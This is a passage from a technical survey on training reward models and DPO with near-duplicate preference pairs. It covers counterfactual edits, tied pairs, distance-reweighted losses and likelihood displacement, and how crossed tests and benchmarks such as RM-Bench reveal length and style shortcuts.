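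The proof assumes that which words are present, which words an edit changes and whether the edit changes the label are all independent. Gardner and colleagues admit that no human editor can achieve this, and they offer the result as a guideline. Editors who insert "not" to create contradictions clearly violate the assumption.

It also describes only the edited examples. If the originals stay in the training set, shares of 70% and 30% average to 50%, which is how "horror" lost its predictive power. A preference pair always contains both versions, so the rule that half of all edits should change the label applies to it only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because, if every edit in a dataset makes a response better or worse, the dataset contains no differences that the reward model should learn to ignore.

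### Varying the edits

To fix incomplete edits, a reviser can list the ways a response can lack the intended feature and make pairs for each. For the train question, the reviser could plant a subtraction error in one answer, misread a row of the timetable in another, and invent a connection in a third. Each type of error should appear in both short and long answers, since otherwise the type could be predicted from length. Joshi and He suggest having a language model rewrite many different parts of a text and asking people to label the results. This would also find edits that leave the quality unchanged.

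An automated reviser may change the wrong feature. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) gives the example of a beer review that praises both smell and taste but is labeled only for smell. If the reviser makes the label negative but rewrites the sentence about taste, the new example trains the model to judge smell by what the review says about taste.

In a simplified version of their analysis, the reviser picks the wrong sentence in a fraction $\alpha$ of cases and writes about the wrong quality equally often. The combined dataset then preserves a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the intended feature's predictive advantage over chance and a fraction $\alpha$ of the shortcut's. If $\alpha$ is 20%, smell keeps 80% of its advantage and taste keeps 20%.

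Plyler and Chi use this to improve the reviser in rounds. A model finds the sentences that best predict the label, the reviser changes those sentences, and the edited data train a better model for finding them. On eight datasets, the final models matched the passages people had marked more closely than the baselines did. But under the theory, if the initial error rate is above a threshold, each round makes the errors worse until the process settles on the shortcut. Someone should therefore check the reviser's changes by hand before the first round.

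### Training on ties

A tied pair contains two responses that are equally good but differ in a shortcut feature. For the train question, both could give 3 hours 20 minutes with the same working, and one could have 20 extra words of padding. The builder trains the reward model to give them equal scores. If $m$ is the gap between the two scores, the loss is the average of the Bradley–Terry losses for the two possible winners:

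$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

It reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal. With a linear reward and a pair difference $d$, one training step changes the weights to

$$w - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{m}{2}\big)\,d.$$

Correctness is the same in both responses, so the tie doesn't affect its weight. Suppose one response is one unit longer. If length has a weight of 1, the tie pushes that weight down with a strength of 0.23. The strength falls to 0.025 at a weight of 0.1 and to zero at a weight of zero. If the weight is negative, the tie pushes it up.

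Tied pairs can therefore distinguish between rewards that fit the matched pairs equally well. In the earlier example where every correct answer was two words longer, the weights (3, 0.3), (3.03, 0) and (0, 30.3) on correctness and length all had the same loss. On a tied pair whose responses differ by 20 words, their losses are 0.70, 0.69 and 15.15, and only the second reward, which ignores length, reaches the minimum.

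Ordinary pairs in the same dataset may counteract the tied pairs. If length helps predict the winner because the model detects correctness imperfectly, the ordinary pairs push the length weight up while the ties push it down, and training settles on a value in between. Moya and colleagues also show that a single tie can increase a model's total reliance on shortcuts. For example, if long responses usually have more bullet points, a tie that lowers the weight on length may cause the ordinary pairs to raise the weight on bullet points by a larger amount.

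They mainly ask which ties to use when training on all of them would take too much compute. A tie whose responses already have equal scores has no effect, so they recommend choosing the ties with the largest score gaps. Finding these ties takes only one pass through the model. Under some assumptions about how the shortcut differences vary, this is the best choice possible using only the gaps. In experiments that included language models, ties selected this way reduced reliance on shortcuts about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

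This rule may select false ties, since a large score gap can also arise when, for instance, the padding introduced an error. Training on such a pair would teach the model to ignore a real fault, so the builder should recheck the selected ties before training.

Ties can also address the traces that a reviser's style leaves in edited answers. If the builder labels an original answer and a sham edit of it (one that leaves the intended feature unchanged) as equal, any weight on the reviser's style counts as an error, and training reduces it.

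### Upgrades, downgrades and unrelated questions

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that combines varied edits with tied pairs. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then improves one of these qualities in a weak answer or worsens one in a strong answer. Unlike CLAIR, which only improved responses, Crome puts revised text on both the winning and the losing side.

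Making tied pairs doesn't require a list of shortcuts. Crome takes two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them equal because neither answers it. If improving an answer also made it longer, the original pair may teach the model to reward length. Pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question teaches it that extra length alone doesn't make an answer better. The ties also train the model to use the prompt, which Mao and colleagues found a strong reward model largely failed to do.

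Srivastava and colleagues added these pairs to UltraFeedback, keeping only those for which an ordinary reward model's prediction was wrong or uncertain. The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench for Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds neutral pairs.

| Training method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
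| Ordinary pairs | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
| RRM | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Crome | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

Crome's advantage over RRM came mostly from safety, and it did worse than RRM on hard chat. The reWordBench results are more relevant here, because that benchmark changes the wording or formatting of responses without changing their meaning. With a model that compares two responses directly instead of scoring each, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change, although its training data included no examples designed around those changes.

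To find out what the ties contributed, Srivastava and colleagues trained one version on the edited pairs alone, and every version with ties did better. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. The best results on reWordBench came from ties in which a language model rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content but kept the losing answer's style.

The difference makes sense because a network could learn to give all off-topic answers the same score and still score longer answers higher among the relevant ones. Ties between two good answers to the same question rule that out, but they require a rewrite that matches the preferred answer's quality. A builder could reasonably use both kinds of tie.

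### Giving the reason for a preference

Annotators can also say why a response won. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attached a short reason to each pair. They tested the method on simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training, so the labels could not show whether size or colour mattered. The reason given was that the cube was larger.

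A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$. The method then splits the learned representation $\phi$ of each robot trajectory into a part along that vector and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Each part contributes to the reward. The training loss requires the part along the reason to explain the preference by itself. It also penalises any difference between the rewards the two trajectories get from the remainder, which treats them as tied on everything except the stated reason.

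When the researchers swapped the colours, a reward model trained only on the picking task's labels ranked 54% of picking pairs correctly. Adding labels from a second task raised this to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. Without the penalty on the remainder, average accuracy over the two tasks fell from 87% to 73%. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, the model still scored 78% on picking.

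The second task probably contributed along with the stated reason. Its larger cube was always blue, so the same reason appeared with opposite colours. Trained on picking alone, the network could have encoded redness along the vector for "larger" and fitted every label. Stated reasons therefore complement varied pairs but don't replace them.

The strict penalty is also less suitable when pairs differ in many legitimate ways. A softer version only requires the stated reason to outweigh the remainder. In another set of tasks, with several possible reasons and misleading background colours, the softer version ranked 79% and 90% of pairs correctly on two tasks after a colour swap, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict version.

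Hwang and colleagues generated all the reasons automatically from the known reward, so the reasons were more reliable than an annotator's would be. They did not test the method on text. But a builder who revises responses could supply equally reliable reasons without extra work, because the instruction to the reviser already states what should differ between the original and revised responses.

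## Training on responses that are almost the same

Even a well-built pair can train a model poorly. The usual loss for reward models gives close pairs less influence than distant ones, and DPO can make the correct response in a close pair less likely.

### Why close pairs have small gradients

The final layer of a reward model works like the linear reward in the second section, with the last hidden state $h$ in place of the list of features. Write $\Delta h$ for the chosen response's hidden state minus the rejected one's, and $m = w \cdot \Delta h$ for the gap between their scores. For the weights $w$ of this score layer, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is

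$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\Delta h, \qquad \lVert \nabla_w \mathcal{L} \rVert = \big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\lVert \Delta h \rVert .$$

The first factor is the prediction error (the probability of the wrong ranking), and the second is the distance between the hidden states. If two pairs both have an error of 0.5, the one at distance 1 has a gradient of length 0.5 and the one at distance 0.1 has a gradient of length 0.05. The effect on the pair's own score gap is proportional to $\lVert \Delta h \rVert^2$, because the change in the weights is proportional to $\Delta h$ and is multiplied by $\Delta h$ again to give the change in the gap. The close pair's gap therefore grows a hundredth as fast.

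Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, derived this result and tested how far it holds for the rest of the network, where they have only an upper bound. In Gemma 2B, the distance between hidden states correlated at 0.93 with the size of the score gap's full gradient. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation was 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, gradients still grew with distance. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs were the closest and had the smallest gradients.

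Small differences are less of a problem when a dataset contains only close pairs, because the builder can raise the learning rate, and common optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps anyway. They are more of a problem when the dataset also contains distant pairs. Suppose the hidden state has one direction for correctness and one for length. Half the pairs are matched and differ by 0.1 in correctness and not at all in length. The other half are distant pairs that differ by 0.6 in correctness and 0.8 in length, a distance of 1. Starting from zero weights, the first step is proportional to (0.7, 0.8), so length gets more weight than correctness even though half the pairs don't differ in length.

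The matched pairs gain influence later in training, as the model learns to rank the loose pairs and its errors on them shrink. But training may stop before that happens. Xie and colleagues trained their reward models for a single pass through the data.

### Reweighting pairs by distance

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\mu}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the average distance is 0.5, a pair at distance 0.1 gets a weight of 5 and a pair at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.5. At the score layer, the size of each update then depends almost entirely on the prediction error. In the mixed dataset above, the first step becomes proportional to (1.6, 0.8), which gives correctness twice the weight of length.

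Xie and colleagues compared NormBT with the ordinary loss for two base models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Base model | Training pairs | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
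| Gemma 2B | Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

Reasoning accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average, while scores in the other categories rose or fell by at most about 2.5 points. In a repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2 ± 2.1 points. The largest improvement came on close pairs. For example, only the NormBT model correctly ranked two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor that differ in a single variable name.

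Replacing the distance between hidden states with cosine similarity eliminated the gain on reasoning. Removing the running average lowered reasoning accuracy to 65.0%, ten points below the accuracy with the ordinary loss. These experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so the gains may differ with Adam.

NormBT cannot distinguish a difficult pair from a mislabelled one. Xie and colleagues note that two responses can be close because the model has trouble detecting a real difference or because they hardly differ. They used curated or human-annotated data, removed pairs with identical ratings, and warn that noisier data may need extra handling. Suppose a model gives the better response in a close pair a 90% chance of winning. The prediction error is 0.1 if the label is right and 0.9 if it is wrong. Before weighting, the wrong label therefore produces an update nine times as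 large, and a weight of 5 makes that update five times larger still. A builder could cap the weights and recheck the labels of close pairs that still have large errors late in training.

Reweighting also changes the size of an update but not its direction. If the correct response is slightly longer in every matched pair, NormBT strengthens the push towards length and the push towards correctness by the same factor.

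### When DPO makes the chosen response less likely

The DPO gradient pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, but the loss depends only on the ratio between them. Suppose the probability of the right answer falls from 10% to 5% and that of the wrong answer falls from 8% to 1%. The right answer goes from 1.25 to five times as likely as the wrong one, so the loss falls. But the model now gives the right answer half as often, and other responses have gained 12 percentage points. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. A reward model does not have this problem, because its scores, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up to a fixed total.

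A pair of responses that differ by one token shows which tokens' probabilities DPO raises or lowers. For example, the chosen response might be "The journey takes 3 hours 20 minutes" and the rejected one the same sentence with "4" in place of "3". A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

- The words "The journey takes" have the same context in both responses, so the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly.
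- At the number, DPO pushes "3" up and "4" down.
- The later tokens are the same but follow different numbers, so their pushes cancel only in part.

If the model's hidden states after "3 hours" and "4 hours" are nearly equal, an update changes its predictions in both places. The net push on a shared later token is then proportional to $p_l - p_w$, where $p_w$ is the token's probability in the chosen response and $p_l$ is its probability in the rejected one. Suppose the model gives "20" a probability of 95% after the right number and 85% after the wrong number, which does not fit the timetable. The difference is −0.10, so the update makes the correct continuation less likely. Each push is small, but a hundred shared tokens may follow an early mistake.

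Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues reported in *Smaug* (2024) that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement in controlled settings. Razin and colleagues found that displacement can happen even when each response is a single token. They proved that the chosen token could never lose probability if the hidden state stayed fixed. But training also moves the hidden state, in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's.

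This can backfire if, for example, the output vectors lie on a scale from no to yes, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by an amount proportional to $-1-(-2) = +1$. This changes the scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" in the ratio −2 to −1 to +1, so "Yes" gains most. Training also raises the score of "No" directly, but this effect may be too weak to compensate. Likewise, teaching the model to prefer "3" to "4" in the train example could favour "2".

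Razin and colleagues tested this by asking models whether they would say a given statement. Each training run used one prompt and two one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over several prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
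| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None of note |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. Displacement is more dangerous when few responses are acceptable. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO lowered scores on maths and reasoning benchmarks in earlier studies. Displacement is therefore a particular concern for pairs that teach factual correctness.

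### A score for risky pairs

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2 .$$

The score is zero if the two sums are equal and becomes more negative as their directions diverge. It tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because a model's hidden states mostly point in similar directions. Razin and colleagues therefore divide each sum by the length of its response when filtering data.

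Models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each from a different part of the CHES ranking. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more when the scores were higher, and rose when they were lowest. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden states predicted displacement. This is somewhat reassuring for people who match pairs on edit distance, but ordinary UltraFeedback pairs are rarely as similar as deliberately edited ones, so the result may not apply to edited pairs.

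One experiment used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and refusals counted as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and another reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B.

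Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores (fewer than 20 pairs) raised the refusal rates instead. It also worked better than keeping all the pairs and adding a supervised term that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses.

Most of the highest-scoring pairs were two refusals or two non-refusals, so the responses did not differ in the intended feature. A right and a wrong answer about the train do differ in it, so they are better material for DPO than two equally correct answers with one marked as preferred. But a CHES filter would probably also discard many of the closest right-and-wrong pairs, which are the ones matching is meant to find. For matched data, the score is more useful as a warning than as a filter, and changing the objective is a better first response to a high score than discarding the pair.

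Later papers still treat displacement as an open problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one step on a single pair raised the chosen response's probability as intended, but related pairs interfered with each other when trained together. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) pointed to the logarithm in the loss as a cause. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 1% to 0.5% lowers the loss as much as doubling the chosen response's from 5% to 10%, so the rejected response can dominate training. In 2026, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* described a tendency for both probabilities to approach zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* linked displacement to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference.

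### Objectives that protect the chosen response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, make a small change to the loss. They multiply the rejected response's score by a factor $f$ just below 1:

$$-\log\sigma(s_w - f\,s_l).$$

This weakens the downward push. The chosen response gains relative to ordinary DPO whenever the gradients of the two responses point in similar directions, as they did for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs, but the gap between the responses is usually smaller. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. For Qwen 2 7B, no fixed value of $f$ beat DPO, but raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 did (7.04 against 6.88).

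With this change, the text that near-duplicates share before their first difference no longer cancels out, and training raises its probability with a net weight of $1-f$. With $f = 0.95$, the model learns to imitate the shared opening at a twentieth of full strength, including the style that matching was supposed to keep it from learning. A supervised term on the chosen response also trains the model to imitate the shared opening.

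Anchored objectives instead control each response's likelihood separately. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that DPO can succeed in three ways: by raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one, by raising both, or by lowering both. Their APO-zero loss aims for the first:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(s_w) + \sigma(s_l).$$

APO-zero pushes each response with strength $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$, where $s$ is the response's score. Both scores start at zero, where the push is strongest. Suppose displacement has lowered the chosen response's score to −0.5 and the rejected one's to −2. APO-zero then pushes the chosen response up with strength 0.24 and the rejected one down with strength 0.10, whereas DPO would push both with strength 0.18. The anchor has no effect at the start, when the two pushes are equal, and little effect once a response's score has fallen far. At a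 score of −5, the upward push is only 0.007.

A second version, APO-down, lowers the chosen response and lowers the rejected one further:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(s_w) - \sigma(s_w - s_l).$$

APO-down makes sense if the model already writes better responses than the chosen ones. It was the best objective for pairs written by other, mostly weaker models, but training with it on the CLAIR revisions made the model worse, and APO-zero did best there. APO-zero is the natural choice when an answer key has confirmed the chosen responses.

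Other methods give more weight to the tokens that differ. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, repair rejected responses and then give each differing token a weight of $1 + \min(1/p, \delta)$, where $p$ is its current probability and $\delta$ is a cap. A differing token with a probability of 25% gets a weight of 5 if $\delta$ is at least 4, while shared tokens keep a weight of 1. Their method outperformed DPO on question answering, maths and instruction following. However, if the reviser also adds a stray "therefore", that token gets extra weight too, so the method can amplify a shortcut along with the correction.

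In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) work with structured records whose right and wrong versions may differ by a single label. They build 60% of their pairs from mistakes the model makes on held-out data, sampling frequent confusions more often, and the rest from cases that experts found ambiguous. To protect correct tokens, they add a supervised term only where the model's confidence is low. On a dataset for extracting information from scientific text, the method improved labelling and linking by 11.6% relative to supervised fine-tuning alone and beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison. The selective term suits near-duplicates because it avoids most of the imitation of shared text that a full supervised term causes.

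### Choosing the objective, the weights and the mix

Developers training a reward model can keep the ordinary loss if all the pairs are about equally close. If some pairs are much closer than others, NormBT with capped weights is worth trying, provided someone has checked the labels of the close pairs.

With DPO, the builder should track the log-probability of the chosen responses on held-out pairs, because neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy reveals displacement. Some decline may be harmless, so it also helps to sample responses to see what has replaced the chosen ones. If wrong responses are becoming more likely, the builder can switch to APO-zero or protect the low-confidence tokens.

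The dataset should include some distant pairs, because a model can't learn from near-duplicates how bad a crude error is, and Huang and Goyal lost most of the benefit of training when they chose pairs for closeness alone. None of these studies varied the share of close pairs and then tested which feature the model learned, so the best mix is unknown. For a reward model, the builder should choose the mix based on how much each pair influences training, rather than on the number of pairs. If close pairs have a distance of 0.1, distant pairs have a distance of 1, and the errors are equal, ten close pairs match the gradient of one distant pair. A length imbalance among the distant pairs can therefore outweigh a much larger set of carefully matched ones, so the distant pairs need the balance checks too.

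## Testing which feature the model learned

Held-out pairs made by the same matching or revision process as the training pairs share their unintended differences, such as six extra words in every correct answer. High accuracy on these held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence about which feature a reward model learned.

### Crossing correctness with length

A better test varies correctness and length independently. For each test question, the builder prepares four answers: correct and short, correct and long, wrong and short, and wrong and long. The table gives invented scores from three reward models for short answers of 60 words and long answers of 160.

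| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Correct, long | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Wrong, short | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Wrong, long | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

Model A rewards only correctness, Model C rewards only length (0.03 points per word), and Model B rewards both. On held-out pairs where the correct answer is six words longer, that answer scores 3.0 points higher than the incorrect one under A, 1.18 higher under B and 0.18 higher under C. All three models therefore score 100% on the ordinary test.

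Comparing the short correct answer with the long wrong one separates model A from B and C. Model A scores the correct answer 3 points higher, while B scores the wrong one 2 points higher and C scores it 3 points higher. Comparing correct and wrong answers of equal length then separates B from C, because B scores the correct answer 1 point higher and C scores both the same.

Write $r_{cs}$, $r_{cl}$, $r_{ws}$ and $r_{wl}$ for the four scores, in the order of the table. The average effects of correctness and length are

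$$E_c = \tfrac12\big[(r_{cs}-r_{ws})+(r_{cl}-r_{wl})\big], \qquad E_l = \tfrac12\big[(r_{cl}-r_{cs})+(r_{wl}-r_{ws})\big],$$

and it follows that

$$r_{cs}-r_{wl} = E_c - E_l, \qquad r_{cl}-r_{ws} = E_c + E_l .$$

The short correct answer scores higher than the long wrong one only if correctness counts for more than the difference in length, so the result depends on how much padding the builder adds. For Model B, an error lowers the score as much as 33 extra words raise it, so B would pass a test with 20 words of padding. Testing several amounts of padding and reporting the break-even point is more informative than reporting a single pass or fail.

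The same writer or reviser should produce all four answers, since otherwise authorship varies along with length. Double rewrites like those of Reber and colleagues are one way to do this. Someone also has to check that the padding adds no new claims, because a false claim would make the long correct answer wrong.

### Contrast sets

Researchers in language understanding developed a related test before reward models were common. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of inputs within a small distance of a test example, each with its own correct label. In practice, experts judged what counted as close. One test example pairs two photographs with a true sentence about two chow dogs standing face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false.

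"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" recommends that a dataset's creators list the abilities it should test, then edit test examples to cover them. They should not look at a model's answers while editing, because the set would then fit that model's weaknesses. For most of the ten datasets in the study, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

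Accuracy on the edited examples is one measure. A stricter measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. The table gives five of the ten results. All figures are percentages except DROP's first two, which are F1 scores.

| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a viewpoint supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
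| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Sentences about two photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Across the ten datasets, model losses ranged from 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM to 25.7 on DROP. The researchers also took the tests themselves on four datasets and lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points. Their largest loss was on Quoref, a reading task where the model lost 15.1 points, so some of the model's loss there may come from harder questions. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and others of that period. Current models would do far better, but the test design is still useful.

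Consistency also applies directly to the crossed test, where a model passes a question only if it scores both correct answers above both wrong ones. Model B ranks the correct answer higher in three of the four correct-against-wrong comparisons on every question, so its accuracy is 75% but its consistency is zero. A model that ranked the answers at random would pass one question in six.

Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model has learned the wrong rule but can't confirm that it has learned the right one, because no set covers every nearby input. They also kept contrast sets out of the training data, since models could learn shortcuts from them too. A builder who trains on revised pairs should likewise keep the test out of the training data and have a different reviser, or a person, write it.

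Labelling each edit by type makes a failure easier to diagnose. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 on edits that added reasoning steps but 47.3 on edits that reordered events. For the train question, the labels could be "subtraction error", "misread timetable" and "invented connection".

### Benchmarks that control style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published equivalent of the crossed test for reward models. It contains correct and incorrect answers to questions in chat, code, maths and safety, most of them written by GPT-4o. Each answer appears in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine results per question. The Easy score averages the three results in which the correct answer has the richer style, the Normal score averages the three in which both answers have the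 same style, and the Hard score averages the three in which the incorrect answer has the richer style.

One of their examples contains a near-duplicate pair. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the statement wrong and lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66. The model ranked the near-duplicates correctly by 0.01 points, but it scored the wrong version with the added remark above the correct statement.

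The model with the best average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard scores for maths and code were only 28.4% and 30.7%. Newer models do much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a later series from the same developer, in which an 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 scored 91.9%, 85.7% and 70.1%. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8% for the Llama version in that series, which requires a Hard score of at least 78%. Developers therefore no longer have to accept a strong style bias.

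Moderate evidence suggests that RM-Bench predicts how models trained with these rewards behave. Liu and colleagues found that RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with performance on later tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but they compared only four reward models.

Test pairs need balance checks as much as training pairs do. In RM-Bench's chat section, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a preference for length lowers even the Normal score. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks its own pairs by testing whether style alone predicts the better response and by having a language model paraphrase every response. The paraphrasing changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points.

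Formatting is easier to isolate than length. For the test pairs in *SteerRM* (2026), a language model writes a Markdown response and then removes only the markup, leaving the words unchanged. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses real conversations. Its benchmark has 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, although the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Such pairs avoid the traces a reviser leaves in the text, but selecting cases where people went against the usual pattern may also select careless ratings.

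### Measuring sensitivity on the pairs themselves

A builder can also test a reward model by changing the surface of one response in an existing pair. *DynaCF*, the 2026 paper whose definition of shortcut learning appeared in the first section, does this with the chosen response. Simple rules produce $K$ variants with different formatting, wordiness or tone but the same content. If $m$ is the original score gap and $m_k$ the gap after the $k$-th change, the pair's sensitivity is

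$$s = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m-m_k| \;+\; \mu\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[m_k<0].$$

The first term is the average change in the gap. The second is the share of variants that score below the rejected response, multiplied by a penalty $\mu$. Suppose a correct answer leads the rejected response by 1.2 points. Without its bullet points it leads by 0.9, and without its padding it trails by 0.1. The average change is 0.8 and half the variants score below the rejected response, so with $\mu = 0.5$ the sensitivity is 1.05.

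Doubling all the scores doubles the formula's first term, so values from different models are comparable only after rescaling. The second term also counts pairs that the model ranked wrongly from the start, and a tester should exclude these. The score gap between near-duplicates is often small, so even slight sensitivity to style can reverse their ranking.

The method also uses the measure during training, multiplying each pair's loss by $\max(0.1,\, 1-s)$. The pair in the example would get the minimum weight of 0.1. Computing the sensitivities once, before training, lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's Hard score on RM-Bench from 41.3% to 38.5%, while updating them throughout training raised it to 50.0%.

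### A higher Hard score can mislead

A rise in the Hard score may mean that a model judges correctness better or only that its preference for length is weaker. Wang, Donoway and Murfet's *Patterning in Practice* (2026) provides a clear case of the second. They estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's losses on RM-Bench's three levels, then reweighted the pairs to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. The table compares their main result with that of *DynaCF*.

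| Base model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighted by effect on RM-Bench | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

Gemma gained 14.2 points on Hard, lost 14.0 on Easy and changed little on Normal. In the crossed test's terms, $E_l$ fell and $E_c$ stayed about the same. The DynaCF models gained on both Hard and Normal without losing on Easy, which suggests that they also got better at judging content.

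The results by subject are more useful than the averages. In chat, the reweighted Gemma model scored 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard, so its bias toward the richer style had practically disappeared. Reweighting changed nothing in code. The Normal score there was about 52%, little better than guessing, and reducing a style bias can't help a model that can't detect the errors.

On harmless questions that sound alarming, the Easy score fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Length had been a helpful clue on these questions, because the correct response is a full answer rather than a short refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs whose rejected responses were short refusals, and an ablation supported this explanation. Reweighting by length alone did even worse, pushing the Hard score above the Easy score and lowering accuracy much more on RewardBench 2, a separate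 benchmark.

The researchers used RM-Bench to set the weights, so it is no longer an independent test of the reweighted model. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. A builder who adjusts the pairs after each crossed test should keep a separate set of questions for the final check.

### When people like the shortcut too

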